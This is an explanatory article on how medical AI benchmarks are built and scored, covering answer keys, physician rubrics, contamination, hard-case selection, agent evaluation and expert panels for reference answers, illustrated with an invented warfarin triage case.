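# Clinician-Verified Reference Answers and Reproducibility in Medical AI Benchmarks

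## What a medical AI benchmark consists of and what rigour requires

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of clinical cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text. A research team runs a model on every case, scores the answers and publishes a number, such as 87% correct. Readers then take that number as a measure of the model's medical knowledge, or of how well it would perform with patients. Whether the score supports either conclusion depends on how the team built and ran the benchmark.

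*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) gathered 388 candidate medical AI benchmarks for an index that ranks models across several benchmarks, and 370 of the candidates had come out in 2025 or 2026. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review of 39 benchmarks, classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mix.

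A benchmark has five parts. The cases are the clinical situations or questions given to the model. The reference answers, which many papers call "ground truth", are the answers or judgements counted as correct. The scoring rule turns the comparison between the model's output and the reference answer into points. A rater or an automated grader applies this rule. A rater is a person who sets a reference answer or scores an output, and an automated grader is a language model that scores other models' answers. The reported score is usually an average over all the cases.

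Clinical judgement can enter at several of these points, depending mostly on the format. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that she hit her head on a cupboard door yesterday and has a headache today. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen, but the urgent matter is a possible bleed inside her skull.

### Multiple choice with an answer key

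To turn her message into a multiple-choice question, the benchmark's builder writes a short description of the patient and four options: take ibuprofen and rest; take paracetamol and wait two days; go to an emergency department today; stop the warfarin and see a family doctor next week. The answer key lists the emergency department, so a model gets one point for choosing it and none for any other option. The reported score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

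A multiple-choice question requires clinical judgement only once, before any model has answered. Whoever writes the answer key decides that same-day assessment is right, and that paracetamol and waiting is wrong rather than second best. A simple program can then mark thousands of answers without a clinician. The drawback is that the model never has to spot the danger unaided, because the right action is among the options.

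MedQA is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, compiled it from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US exam, with 1,273 set aside for testing. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, a recent episode of unprotected sex, white cells in his urine and a negative urine culture, and asks for the cause. The answer marked correct is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The questions came from real and mock exams freely available online. The team removed duplicates and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four. The clinical judgement in MedQA therefore comes largely from the people who wrote the exams. Jin and colleagues brought in two medical experts to check whether a collection of textbooks held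 enough evidence to answer a sample of the questions, rather than to verify the answers.

Marking can go wrong even when the answer is a single letter. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models tested on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, lost points for correct choices because they ignored the formatting instructions. One strong model sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt required a brief answer. The team wrote a marking program that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. A stricter program would have given the same answers lower scores.

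MedQA is now of little use for evaluating the best models. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to score 100% on it. A perfect score means the model chose the answer marked correct in the key every time, including on any question where the key is wrong.

### Free text scored by a rubric

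The same woman could instead get a written reply, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The benchmark then needs a way to score prose, such as a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Suppose a physician writes five criteria for this case, and a model's reply warns against ibuprofen, clearly lists danger signs, and advises her to skip her warfarin and see her family doctor this week.

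| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her, in the first two sentences, to go to an emergency department today | +10 | No | 0 |
| Advises against ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Uses words that a lay reader understands | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Tells her to stop warfarin without medical advice | −8 | Yes | −8 |

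The score is the sum of points for all the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points on offer:

(7 + 5 + 3 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 7 / 25 = 28%

Choosing the criteria, wording them and assigning their points all require judgement. If the physician had given the emergency criterion 5 points instead of 10, the same reply would have scored 7 out of 20, or 35%.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the model must write the best reply to the user's last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, a press report of the launch, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Warner and colleagues count 48,562 criteria in all, which cover matters such as factual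 accuracy and whether the reply seeks missing information. Of the conversations, 3,671 also have criteria from a shared list of 34, which several physicians validated and which cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *ClinConsensus* is a Chinese benchmark with its own rubrics, report that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria and that a language model generated most of the conversations.

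In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply, but an automated grader, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, decides whether each reply meets each criterion. That decision also takes judgement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that when physicians made it themselves, they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of reply and criterion.

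How a benchmark handles negative scores also affects its results. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a case in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding and has falling blood pressure. Their company's assistant earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for failing to tell the user to call for emergency help, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25. Under the rule as they describe it, a negative result becomes zero. For HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of 525 queries from clinicians, the InclusionMed Collaboration instead averaged the scores for all replies first and applied the cutoff only to the final mean. Under that rule, the haemophilia reply would lower the average by counting as −12% rather than zero.

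A percentage from a rubric benchmark means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule. Zheng and colleagues give each case 30 equally weighted criteria and award nothing to a reply that meets fewer than ten, reasoning that scattered correct points do not add up to usable advice. A reply that meets 15 criteria scores 50% as a plain average but about 29% under their rule. Across the 11 models they tested, plain averages ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, and scores under the threshold rule from 17.8% to 32.9%. Both sets of scores came from the same replies and the same judgements on each criterion.

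### Free text rated by clinicians on a scale

Clinicians can also rate the reply to the woman on warfarin, for example from 1 to 5 each for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If three doctors rate its accuracy, one might give it 4 because the advice on ibuprofen is correct, and another might give it 1 because a woman who followed it might bleed to death at home. If the third gives it 3, the reported score is the average, 2.7.

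When doctors rate each reply directly, their ratings serve as the reference, instead of an answer written in advance. Because every reply gets a new clinical judgement, a doctor can catch a danger that no rubric author foresaw. But the score then depends on which doctors did the rating and what each of them understands by a 3. A benchmark builder can reduce the room for interpretation, though not eliminate it, by describing every point on the scale, for instance by reserving 1 for advice that could cause serious harm.

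The other difficulty with ratings is cost, because they have to be collected again for each new model, whereas an answer key or rubric can be reused. Warner and colleagues describe human grading as expensive and hard to scale, and their suite uses language models to rate summaries of doctor-patient conversations from 1 to 5. These scores look the same as clinicians' ratings, so readers have to check whether a person or a model assigned them.

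### Four questions about a reported score

In all three formats, how far anyone should trust the final number comes down to four questions:

1. Are the reference answers right?
2. Who says so?
3. Are there enough cases?
4. Could someone else get the same result?

A reference answer that is wrong, outdated or impossible to derive from the case is a label error. Both answer keys and rubrics can contain such errors. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, partly tests this objection on HealthBench Professional. It used a language model and manual checks to compare 985 clinical criteria with published guidelines. It found direct support for 881, nothing relevant for 67 and a contradiction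 for 28. For the other nine, the guideline acknowledged a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus. Most of the physicians' criteria can therefore be traced to a guideline after the fact, but 28 contradictions are enough to matter when models' scores are close.

Besides correct reference answers, a benchmark needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exam with no label errors would still have low validity as a test of caring for patients if it only measured recall. The 2025 systematic review calls exam scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness", citing scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge benchmarks and 45% to 69% on practice benchmarks. These scores are not directly comparable, because one is a share of right options and the other a share of rubric points. A study cited in the review provides better evidence.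 It found that diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% in conversations with several turns. Contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data, also reduces validity. MedQA is clearly at risk because its questions were on the open web before the benchmark existed.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when the rater or the occasion changes. It includes inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same judgement. When raters disagree, a careful team follows a set procedure to resolve the difference, known as adjudication. The choice of raters can also directly affect a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues based their threshold of ten criteria on physicians' answers to 285 of the cases, and these answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria. Of the 135 physicians who wrote or scored those answers,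 80 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. A more senior group might well have produced a different threshold.

The number of cases limits how precise a score can be. A confidence interval shows how far a score could be off because the benchmark tests only a sample of all possible cases. For a score of 69.67% on MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks, the systematic review gives a 95% interval of 64.2% to 74.6%. For a score of 60% on the 5,000 conversations of HealthBench, the interval is 58.6% to 61.3%. An index that combines several benchmarks can still depend on a small set of cases. One of the five benchmarks in the InclusionMed index has only 22 cases but carries a fifth of the weight. Failing one of those cases instead of passing it lowers a model's overall score by 0.9 points, while only 0.2 points separate the models in first and third place.

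The last question covers both repeatability and reproducibility, which people often confuse. Repeatability means that the same model gives the same result under the same conditions. Language models can word their replies differently on each run, which is one reason to run a case more than once; the InclusionMed Collaboration scored eight runs for every case in HealthBench Professional. Reproducibility means that other people, or slightly changed conditions, give the same result. A different grader alone could change the result. Warner and colleagues replaced HealthBench's official grader with a cheaper model, so their scores may not match OpenAI's. Other teams often lack the information or material they need to try to reproduce a result. The systematic review found that ten of its 39 benchmarks reported too little about their methods for a full assessment. Of the 388 candidates for the InclusionMed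 index, 104 came with enough material to reproduce directly, and 93 had no public material.

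## Choosing the task and the cases

Building a benchmark starts with stating the ability it should measure. "Clinical reasoning" is too vague, because almost any set of medical questions would fit it. A team that had the woman on warfarin in mind might instead write "the ability to recommend, from one written message from an adult, how soon and where the person should seek care." This definition excludes children and telephone calls, so the team knows which cases to collect. Some cases must describe people who can safely stay at home, since otherwise a model that sent everyone to an emergency department could score 100%.

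Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. Bean and colleagues advise builders to write a precise definition, state what it excludes and score the parts of a composite skill separately. In the triage example, missed emergencies and needless emergency visits would each get a score, because a single average could hide that a model reduces one error by making more of the other.

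### Testing whether the cases measure the ability

A team can test construct validity. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) takes three checks from psychology. Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as correct diagnoses in real patients. Content validity means that the cases cover the whole field in sensible proportions. Construct validity in its narrower sense means that differences between models' scores come from differences in the ability being tested, so that a more able model ranks higher.

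They tried all three on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each exam question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and looked for ten notes in which a physician had named it in the assessment and plan. They compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matched patients. Llama 3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and was right about 48% of the patients. On patients matched to questions it had answered correctly, it was right 56% of the time. If the exam were perfectly predictive, that figure would be near 100%. GPT-4 answered 71% of the questions correctly but was right about only 28% of the patients, and 29% of those matched to its correct answers. Across the seven models with published results, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is roughly zero.

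This is stronger evidence that the check is feasible than that MedQA is worthless. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with medicine. The same diagnosis can also be much harder to reach in one patient than in another. The content check is easier to interpret. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and real notes mention far more medical concepts than its tidy case descriptions.

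A team can avoid that kind of imbalance by listing the field's tasks before collecting any cases. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) follows this order. Clinicians validated its list, which has five broad categories, including decision support, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients.

### How far exam scores predict clinical performance

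The largest attempt to answer this question is a meta-analysis by Kim and Yoon (2025), *Questioning Our Questions*. They collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies, each comparing at least three models. For each clinical task, they checked whether the models ranked in the same order as on exam-style benchmarks. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and gave larger evaluations more weight. Of 15 benchmarks, MedQA had the highest correlation with the clinical rankings, at 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average.

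How well MedQA predicted performance depended on the task:

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Tasks analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, because much of the performance the analysis measured was on exams. Two thirds of the evaluations were multiple choice, and 39% used board examinations or quizzes. MedQA scores correlated at 0.76 with board examination results but at 0.54 with clinical vignette results.

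The data were also limited. Studies compared an average of 3.6 models per task. With only three models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. The studies also predate most models that reason at length before answering.

In the same analysis, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at about 0.54, almost as well as MedQA. Much of what both benchmarks measure may therefore be a model's general ability rather than its medical knowledge.

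*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found far higher scores on knowledge tests than on practice tests. The review places low certainty in such comparisons because model versions and metrics differ between benchmarks. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The lowest practice score, 45.8%, comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of complex cases on which practising physicians averaged 20%, so it is not evidence that a model knows medicine but cannot practise it. The review's safety range of 40% to 50% comes from a single benchmark. It is reasonable to conclude that exam scores overstate what a model can do in a clinic, but the size of the gap is unknown.

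### Where the cases come from

A team that needs something closer to practice has five main sources to choose from, and the more realistic ones generally cost more.

| Source | Cost | What it leaves out | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Low, because questions and answer key exist | Conversation, missing information, care over time | Very likely, often with the answers |
| Written vignettes | Clinicians' time to write and check them | The clutter and contradictions of real notes | Unlikely until publication |
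| Published case reports | Moderate, for turning articles into questions | Ordinary patients with ordinary illnesses | Likely, except for recent reports |
| De-identified records | High, for access, privacy review and removing names | Whatever staff did not write down | Unlikely while the records stay private |
| Real clinician queries | High, for collecting queries and setting new reference answers | Questions that clinicians did not think to ask | Unlikely at first, unless a developer trains on the queries |

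Most of the very large benchmarks are built from exam questions. MedMCQA, for example, has more than 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams. These questions retain features that suited their original purpose, such as almost always supplying enough information to answer, whereas a clinician often has to notice first that something is missing. According to the 2025 review, only three of 18 knowledge benchmarks ever accept "insufficient information" as a correct response.

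Vignettes give the builder the most control. A physician can write the warfarin case twice, with and without the blow to the head, and see whether the model's advice changes. In 2026, researchers used vignettes to test the triage advice of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. The weakness is that the vignette's author chooses the details and tends to include the ones that matter.

Case reports and hospital records both describe real patients, but the mix of patients differs. DiagnosisArena's 1,113 cases come from ten leading medical journals, whose editors favour rare and instructive cases. MedAgentBench's tasks use records from Stanford Hospital, in which common illnesses appear often. Hospitals are often reluctant to share such data. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could instead check public benchmarks against their records in house and publish only the results.

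Real queries from clinicians come closest to how doctors use these tools, which is why a 2026 test of clinical AI products drew on them. But the queries still depend on who uses a tool and for what. For example, doctors who already distrust a chatbot on drug doses will rarely ask it about doses.

The builder also has to decide which items to take from the source. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks used only data that was readily available, and that 17% used at least some random sampling. Sampling at random within groups, such as specialty and urgency, lets the builder say which larger pool of cases the score describes. A small set drawn this way can be more informative than a much larger one. MedBench-Platform has 300,901 questions, but according to the 2025 review, experts checked few of them individually.

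### Contamination and what the defences achieve

Contamination inflates a score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can work out 70% of the questions in a benchmark and has memorised the answers to 30% of them, easy and hard alike. It will score 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.70) = 79%. The memorised answers won't help with a new patient, and the extra nine points make comparisons misleading, since an equally able model that has memorised nothing will score 70%.

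Bean and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem. When developers work for years to improve their scores on one popular benchmark, they end up keeping the methods that happen to suit it, even if nobody trains on its questions.

Suspicion of contamination can be enough to discredit a result. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how OpenEvidence raised this suspicion about a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general models beat specialist tools, including OpenEvidence's own, on popular medical benchmarks. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to OpenEvidence's perfect score on MedQA.

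Builders have four common defences, and none of them is complete.

Keeping the test set unpublished is the strongest protection, because developers cannot train on questions they never receive. However, outsiders then cannot check the reference answers, and the benchmark's owner has to run every test. Running a model through its developer's online service also sends the questions to that developer. A common compromise is to publish some of the cases and withhold a comparable set. If a model does much better on the published cases, it was probably trained on them.

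A benchmark can use cases published after a model's training data ends, since a case report from November cannot be in data that ends in June. This works only for models with an earlier cut-off, and the next generation may well have been trained on the report. The builder also has to know the cut-off date, and has to switch off web search so that the model cannot look up the case.

A **marker string**, or "canary" string, is a unique run of random characters that the builder puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included the benchmark. This method depends on developers' cooperation and misses copies that circulate without the string, including existing copies of old exam questions.

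**Reworded questions.** Rewording a question without changing the medicine is more useful for detecting contamination than for preventing it. Bean and colleagues point to GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in their training data. A lower score after rewording does not prove contamination, because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing anyway, and a model that has memorised the original case may still score just as well on the new version. A clinician has to check each new version, because a small edit to a patient's age or medication can change the right answer.

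### Choosing cases because they are hard

A benchmark on which every model scores 98% cannot show which model is better, so builders often look for hard cases. For HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, OpenAI started from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and AI models and kept 525, partly because they were hard for its own models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the 525 came from red teaming, in which doctors look for a model's weaknesses. The hardest conversations were 3.5 times as common in the final set as in the original pool.

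The first effect is on the level of the scores. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while replies written by physicians scored 43.7. None of these scores measures how well the doctors or the models handle an ordinary day's queries.

HealthBench, an earlier benchmark, shows how large this effect can be. OpenAI reported results for the same models on the full set and on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 especially difficult cases. GPT-5-thinking fell from 67.2% to 46.2%, o4-mini from 50.1% to 17.5%, and GPT-4o from 32.0% to 0.0%. A second chart from OpenAI brings the total to ten models, which rank in the same order on both sets. But GPT-5-thinking scored 1.3 times as high as o4-mini on the full set and 2.6 times as high on the hard one, so a company could advertise either ratio.

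Selection also affects comparisons between developers, by putting the model used to find the hard cases at a disadvantage. These charts cannot show this second effect because all ten models were OpenAI's. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of the same 100 cases, with only ten failures in common. The builder tests A, then makes every case that A failed count 3.5 times. A now scores 80 / 150 = 53% and B scores 105 / 150 = 70%, although they are equally good on the original cases.

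On that reasoning, HealthBench Professional should be somewhat unfair to OpenAI's models, or at least to the ones used to select the cases. Later OpenAI models may instead have an advantage if the company has since worked on the weaknesses its doctors found. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 at launch, 1.1 points below GPT-5.4, and either bias could be larger than that gap.

A builder can reduce this bias by using models from several developers to select cases, or by having clinicians judge difficulty without seeing any model's answers. It also helps to publish results for a random sample of the original pool. If the builder states how much more likely each case was to be chosen, others can correct for it. In the invented example, both models return to 80% when the cases that A failed have their weight divided by 3.5.

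Some of the difficulty may come from the test program rather than the case. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found that 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up message from the user, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The usual test program passes on only the last message, so the model doesn't receive the earlier question that identifies the diet. When they supplied the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 52.2% to 58.5% with one of their graders. They work for the company that sells the system, but readers can easily confirm the problem from the published cases.

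### Scoring what an agent does along the way

Even a complete conversation is too little to test an AI agent, which takes a series of actions, such as searching a patient's record, ordering a blood test and then deciding on a scan. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring only the agent's final answer misses much of what makes care good or bad. A benchmark that checks only the diagnosis would give full marks to an agent that correctly diagnosed a patient with abdominal pain after ordering six unnecessary tests, or by making a lucky early guess.

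They propose scoring three further things. Action appropriateness is whether each step made sense at the time. Process safety is whether the agent avoided dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking for contraindications. Resource stewardship is whether it avoided needless tests, referrals and costs. PhysicianBench already works partly this way. *InclusionMed* describes it as having 100 cases with a total of 670 checkpoints. A program verifies what the agent changed in the health record, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation.

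The main difficulty is that good doctors do things in different orders. A benchmark that accepted only one sequence would penalise an agent for a sound alternative, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend defining a range of acceptable practice, based on guidelines, expert consensus and observed care. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a different decision is not automatically an error, but the reasoning behind it must be safe, based on evidence and suited to the patient. Expert panels would have to set these limits for every case, which makes such benchmarks expensive. Agents could also learn to meet the checkpoints without giving better care.

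There is less agreement on how much weight to give the process relative to the result. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) treats patients' outcomes only as confirmation, because hospital admissions or the loss of a transplanted kidney depend on much besides the agent and can take years to appear. It adds that an agent has not failed if its process improves while short-term outcomes stay the same. That is sensible for a short trial, but if process scores kept rising over a longer period without any benefit to patients, that would suggest the benchmark is rewarding the wrong steps.

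## Setting the reference answers

Once a team has its cases, it must decide which answers count as correct. Sometimes a fact settles the question, as when a scan shows whether a woman on warfarin is bleeding inside her skull. More often the question calls for judgement, such as how soon a doctor should see her, and the team must choose whose judgement to use and how to collect it. This choice is called the reference standard, and seven kinds are common.

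| Reference standard | When it is fit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test result or patient outcome | The question is about a fact, such as a diagnosis | Tests make errors, and a good decision can have a bad outcome |
| Guideline | A current recommendation covers the case directly | It goes out of date, varies by country or does not fit the patient |
| Exam key | The benchmark measures recall | It repeats the exam writer's errors, and often nobody knows who wrote it |
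| Single clinician | Pilot work, or simple facts such as a dose in a record | One person's slips and habits become the key |
| Panel vote | Judgements with a few possible answers | Raters share a mistake, or no answer wins a majority |
| Panel with adjudication | Difficult cases where a wrong key would matter | It is slow and costly, and a senior voice can dominate |
| Model-written answer checked by a clinician | Large numbers of answers that are quick to verify | The clinician approves errors that are easy to miss |

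### Test results, outcomes and guidelines

A test result is a good reference only for the question that the test answers. If a woman's scan shows no bleed, a model that told her to stay at home was lucky, because nobody could have ruled out a bleed from her message. A benchmark that scored advice against outcomes would still give the model credit.

Tests can also be less certain than their reputation suggests. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, reaches only moderate agreement in dermatology, although it is the field's gold standard. Doctors also mainly biopsy patients they are worried about, so a benchmark limited to biopsied skin would leave out most harmless moles.

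*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that most conditions have no single error-free test. It describes three ways to combine several imperfect pieces of evidence. A composite standard applies a fixed rule, for instance to the results of a culture and a genetic test for the same infection. Latent class analysis uses a statistical model to infer who has the disease from the pattern of test results. In a panel diagnosis, a group of experts weighs the evidence.

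Guidelines are easy to apply and cite. They work well for questions they address directly, such as the usual first antibiotic for a simple bladder infection, but less well for patients with several illnesses. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of a language model's recommendations on breathing support. They found 19 consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 13. In six cases the model had left out clinically important information, and in three its explanation contained an error. A benchmark that used the guidelines alone would have scored the model at 95%, compared with 65% based on the physicians' agreement, though 20 cases are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

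Recommendations also change. Lee (2026), in *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, recalls training as an emergency physician in the 1990s, when a campaign to treat pain as "the fifth vital sign" was growing. By 2001 the main accreditor of US hospitals had written the idea into its standards. Lee prescribed opioids in line with this and now believes those prescriptions helped start an epidemic of addiction. An answer key from that period could have marked a doctor wrong for being cautious with opioids. A benchmark builder who relies on a guideline should therefore record its title, version and date beside each answer, so that others can tell when the answer needs review.

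Many published evaluations still check answers only against a guideline. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that 12 had no expert comparison and measured models only against other models or the text of a guideline. Fourteen studies, possibly including some of those 12, judged correctness by agreement with a guideline without considering the clinical context. Context matters a great deal in infectious disease because the right antibiotic depends on local patterns of bacterial resistance, and six of the studies left out such local information.

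The exact share of studies without experts is uncertain. Elsewhere in the review, Gorenshtein and colleagues list specialists as the comparator in eight studies, guidelines in eight, other models in 13 and no comparator in two. If each study appears only once in that list, 23 of the 31 lacked a specialist comparison, not 12. They also rated the reference standard in 27 studies as having a low risk of bias, which is hard to reconcile with either number. By either count, many studies had no clinician to catch a guideline answer that did not suit the patient. Comparison with another model is weaker still, because both models can make the same error.

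### From one clinician to a panel

Asking one experienced clinician solves the problem of context but leaves nobody to notice that clinician's mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, NOHARM, built from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Each case therefore came with a real specialist's answer. When other specialists reviewed the cases, they made minor changes to 61% of them, adding a test or an acceptable alternative, or filling in a missing detail of the case. Most of these changes were probably improvements rather than corrections of dangerous errors, but scoring against the original answers would still have penalised some models for sensible advice.

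A panel reduces dependence on one person only if its members work separately and somebody records what they did. A sound procedure has five steps.

1. **Write the instructions.** They define every label, list the information that raters may use and explain what to do when a detail is missing. In the warfarin case, "today" could mean within the hour or before midnight, and two doctors who agree about the medicine might choose different labels.
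2. **Run a pilot round.** All the raters label the same small batch, perhaps 20 cases, and compare their answers. Where they differ because an instruction is vague, the team rewrites it. The raters then label the pilot cases afresh, or the team drops them.
3. **Collect independent judgements.** Each rater works alone, without seeing the other raters' answers or the output of any model.
4. **Adjudicate disagreements.** The team follows a rule that it fixed before the first vote, such as a discussion followed by a second vote, or a decision by an additional expert.
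5. **Keep every original vote.** The file holds each rater's first answer, the final answer and the reason for any change.

*A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* provides an example of independent labeling. To evaluate a new test, the researchers needed to know which patients had a bacterial infection. Three physicians reviewed each patient's full record and labeled the case bacterial, viral, no infectious disease or indeterminate. They did not see one another's labels, to avoid group pressure, or the result of the new test. A label became the reference answer if at least two physicians chose it.

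That second kind of blinding is just as important for AI. A rater who knows the model's answer may lean towards it or become stricter out of distrust, and either reaction changes the model's score. Gorenshtein and colleagues found no blinding in 24 of the 31 studies they examined.

Adjudication is good at correcting slips. A doctor who overlooked the word "warfarin" will usually change the answer when a colleague points it out. Adjudication works less well when raters defer to the most senior person. An adjudicator who reads each rater's written reasons without names avoids some of that pressure. Of the 81 panel studies that Bertens and colleagues examined, only 29 reported how they handled disagreements. Among the 63 that gave the size of the panel, the most common size was two, which cannot produce a majority when the members disagree.

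Studies still often report incompletely on their expert panels. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 standards for this reporting, covering topics such as instructions, training, blinding and conflicts of interest. They applied the standards to 30 published studies and found that the studies failed to meet a third of them on average. Benchmark builders can also use the list to plan a panel before recruiting anyone.

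Later studies may need the record of original votes. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists on SCIN, a public collection of patients' skin photographs. Because of how the public files stored the diagnoses, the researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which. They started with 318 suitable cases and ended up with 78. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists than the 240 left out, so the sample was probably unusually hard.

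### Why raters should not start from a draft

Having a language model write the reference answers and clinicians check them can save time, but it changes the clinicians' task. Some labels in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, came from a model. A doctor who reads a draft decides whether it is acceptable instead of working out from the case what the patient needs, which is easier and sets a lower bar. The draft also pulls the doctor towards its answer, an effect known as anchoring.

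Reviewers are most likely to miss omissions. Suppose a draft advises the woman on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, take paracetamol and watch for vomiting or confusion. Every sentence is defensible, and a tired reviewer could approve the draft without noticing that it leaves out the advice to go to hospital. In tests on NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors. Wu and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a usually accurate system too much, which can make the remaining errors harder to catch as accuracy improves. They were writing about doctors who use AI at work, so their warning is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, although raters who review drafts do much the same job.

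Anchoring could make a benchmark favor the model that drafted its reference answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's draft is wrong in 10% of cases and that each of three reviewers independently accepts a wrong draft half the time. A majority will then approve half of the wrong drafts, so 5% of the final answers will be the model's own mistakes. If the team later tests that model and it repeats those mistakes, they will be marked correct, while a model that answers those cases correctly will lose points.

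If a team can't do without drafts, it can have raters write their own answer before they read each one. It can also plant known errors in a few drafts and report how many the raters catch. The team can then at least estimate how many errors remain in the answer key.

### What a majority vote can fix

Voting works because independent raters tend to make different mistakes. Take three raters who each choose correctly between two options 85% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

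0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

So the panel is right about 94% of the time, nine points better than any of its members. With more than two options, at least two raters are still equally likely to pick the right answer, but some of the remaining 6% will be three-way splits instead of wrong majorities.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. In medicine that is often false. The case description may leave out the decisive detail, or all three raters may have learned the same outdated rule. If 10% of the cases mislead all three, the majority vote can be right on at most 90% of cases, however good the raters are on the rest.

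For a fair comparison, every rater's overall accuracy must be 85% in both situations. If 10% of cases mislead everyone, each rater must therefore be right in 94.4% of the remaining cases, since 0.944 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85. The panel improves accuracy much less in this situation.

| | Independent errors | 10% of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 85% | 85% |
| Majority of three is right | 94% | 89% |
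| Majority of five is right | 97% | 90% |
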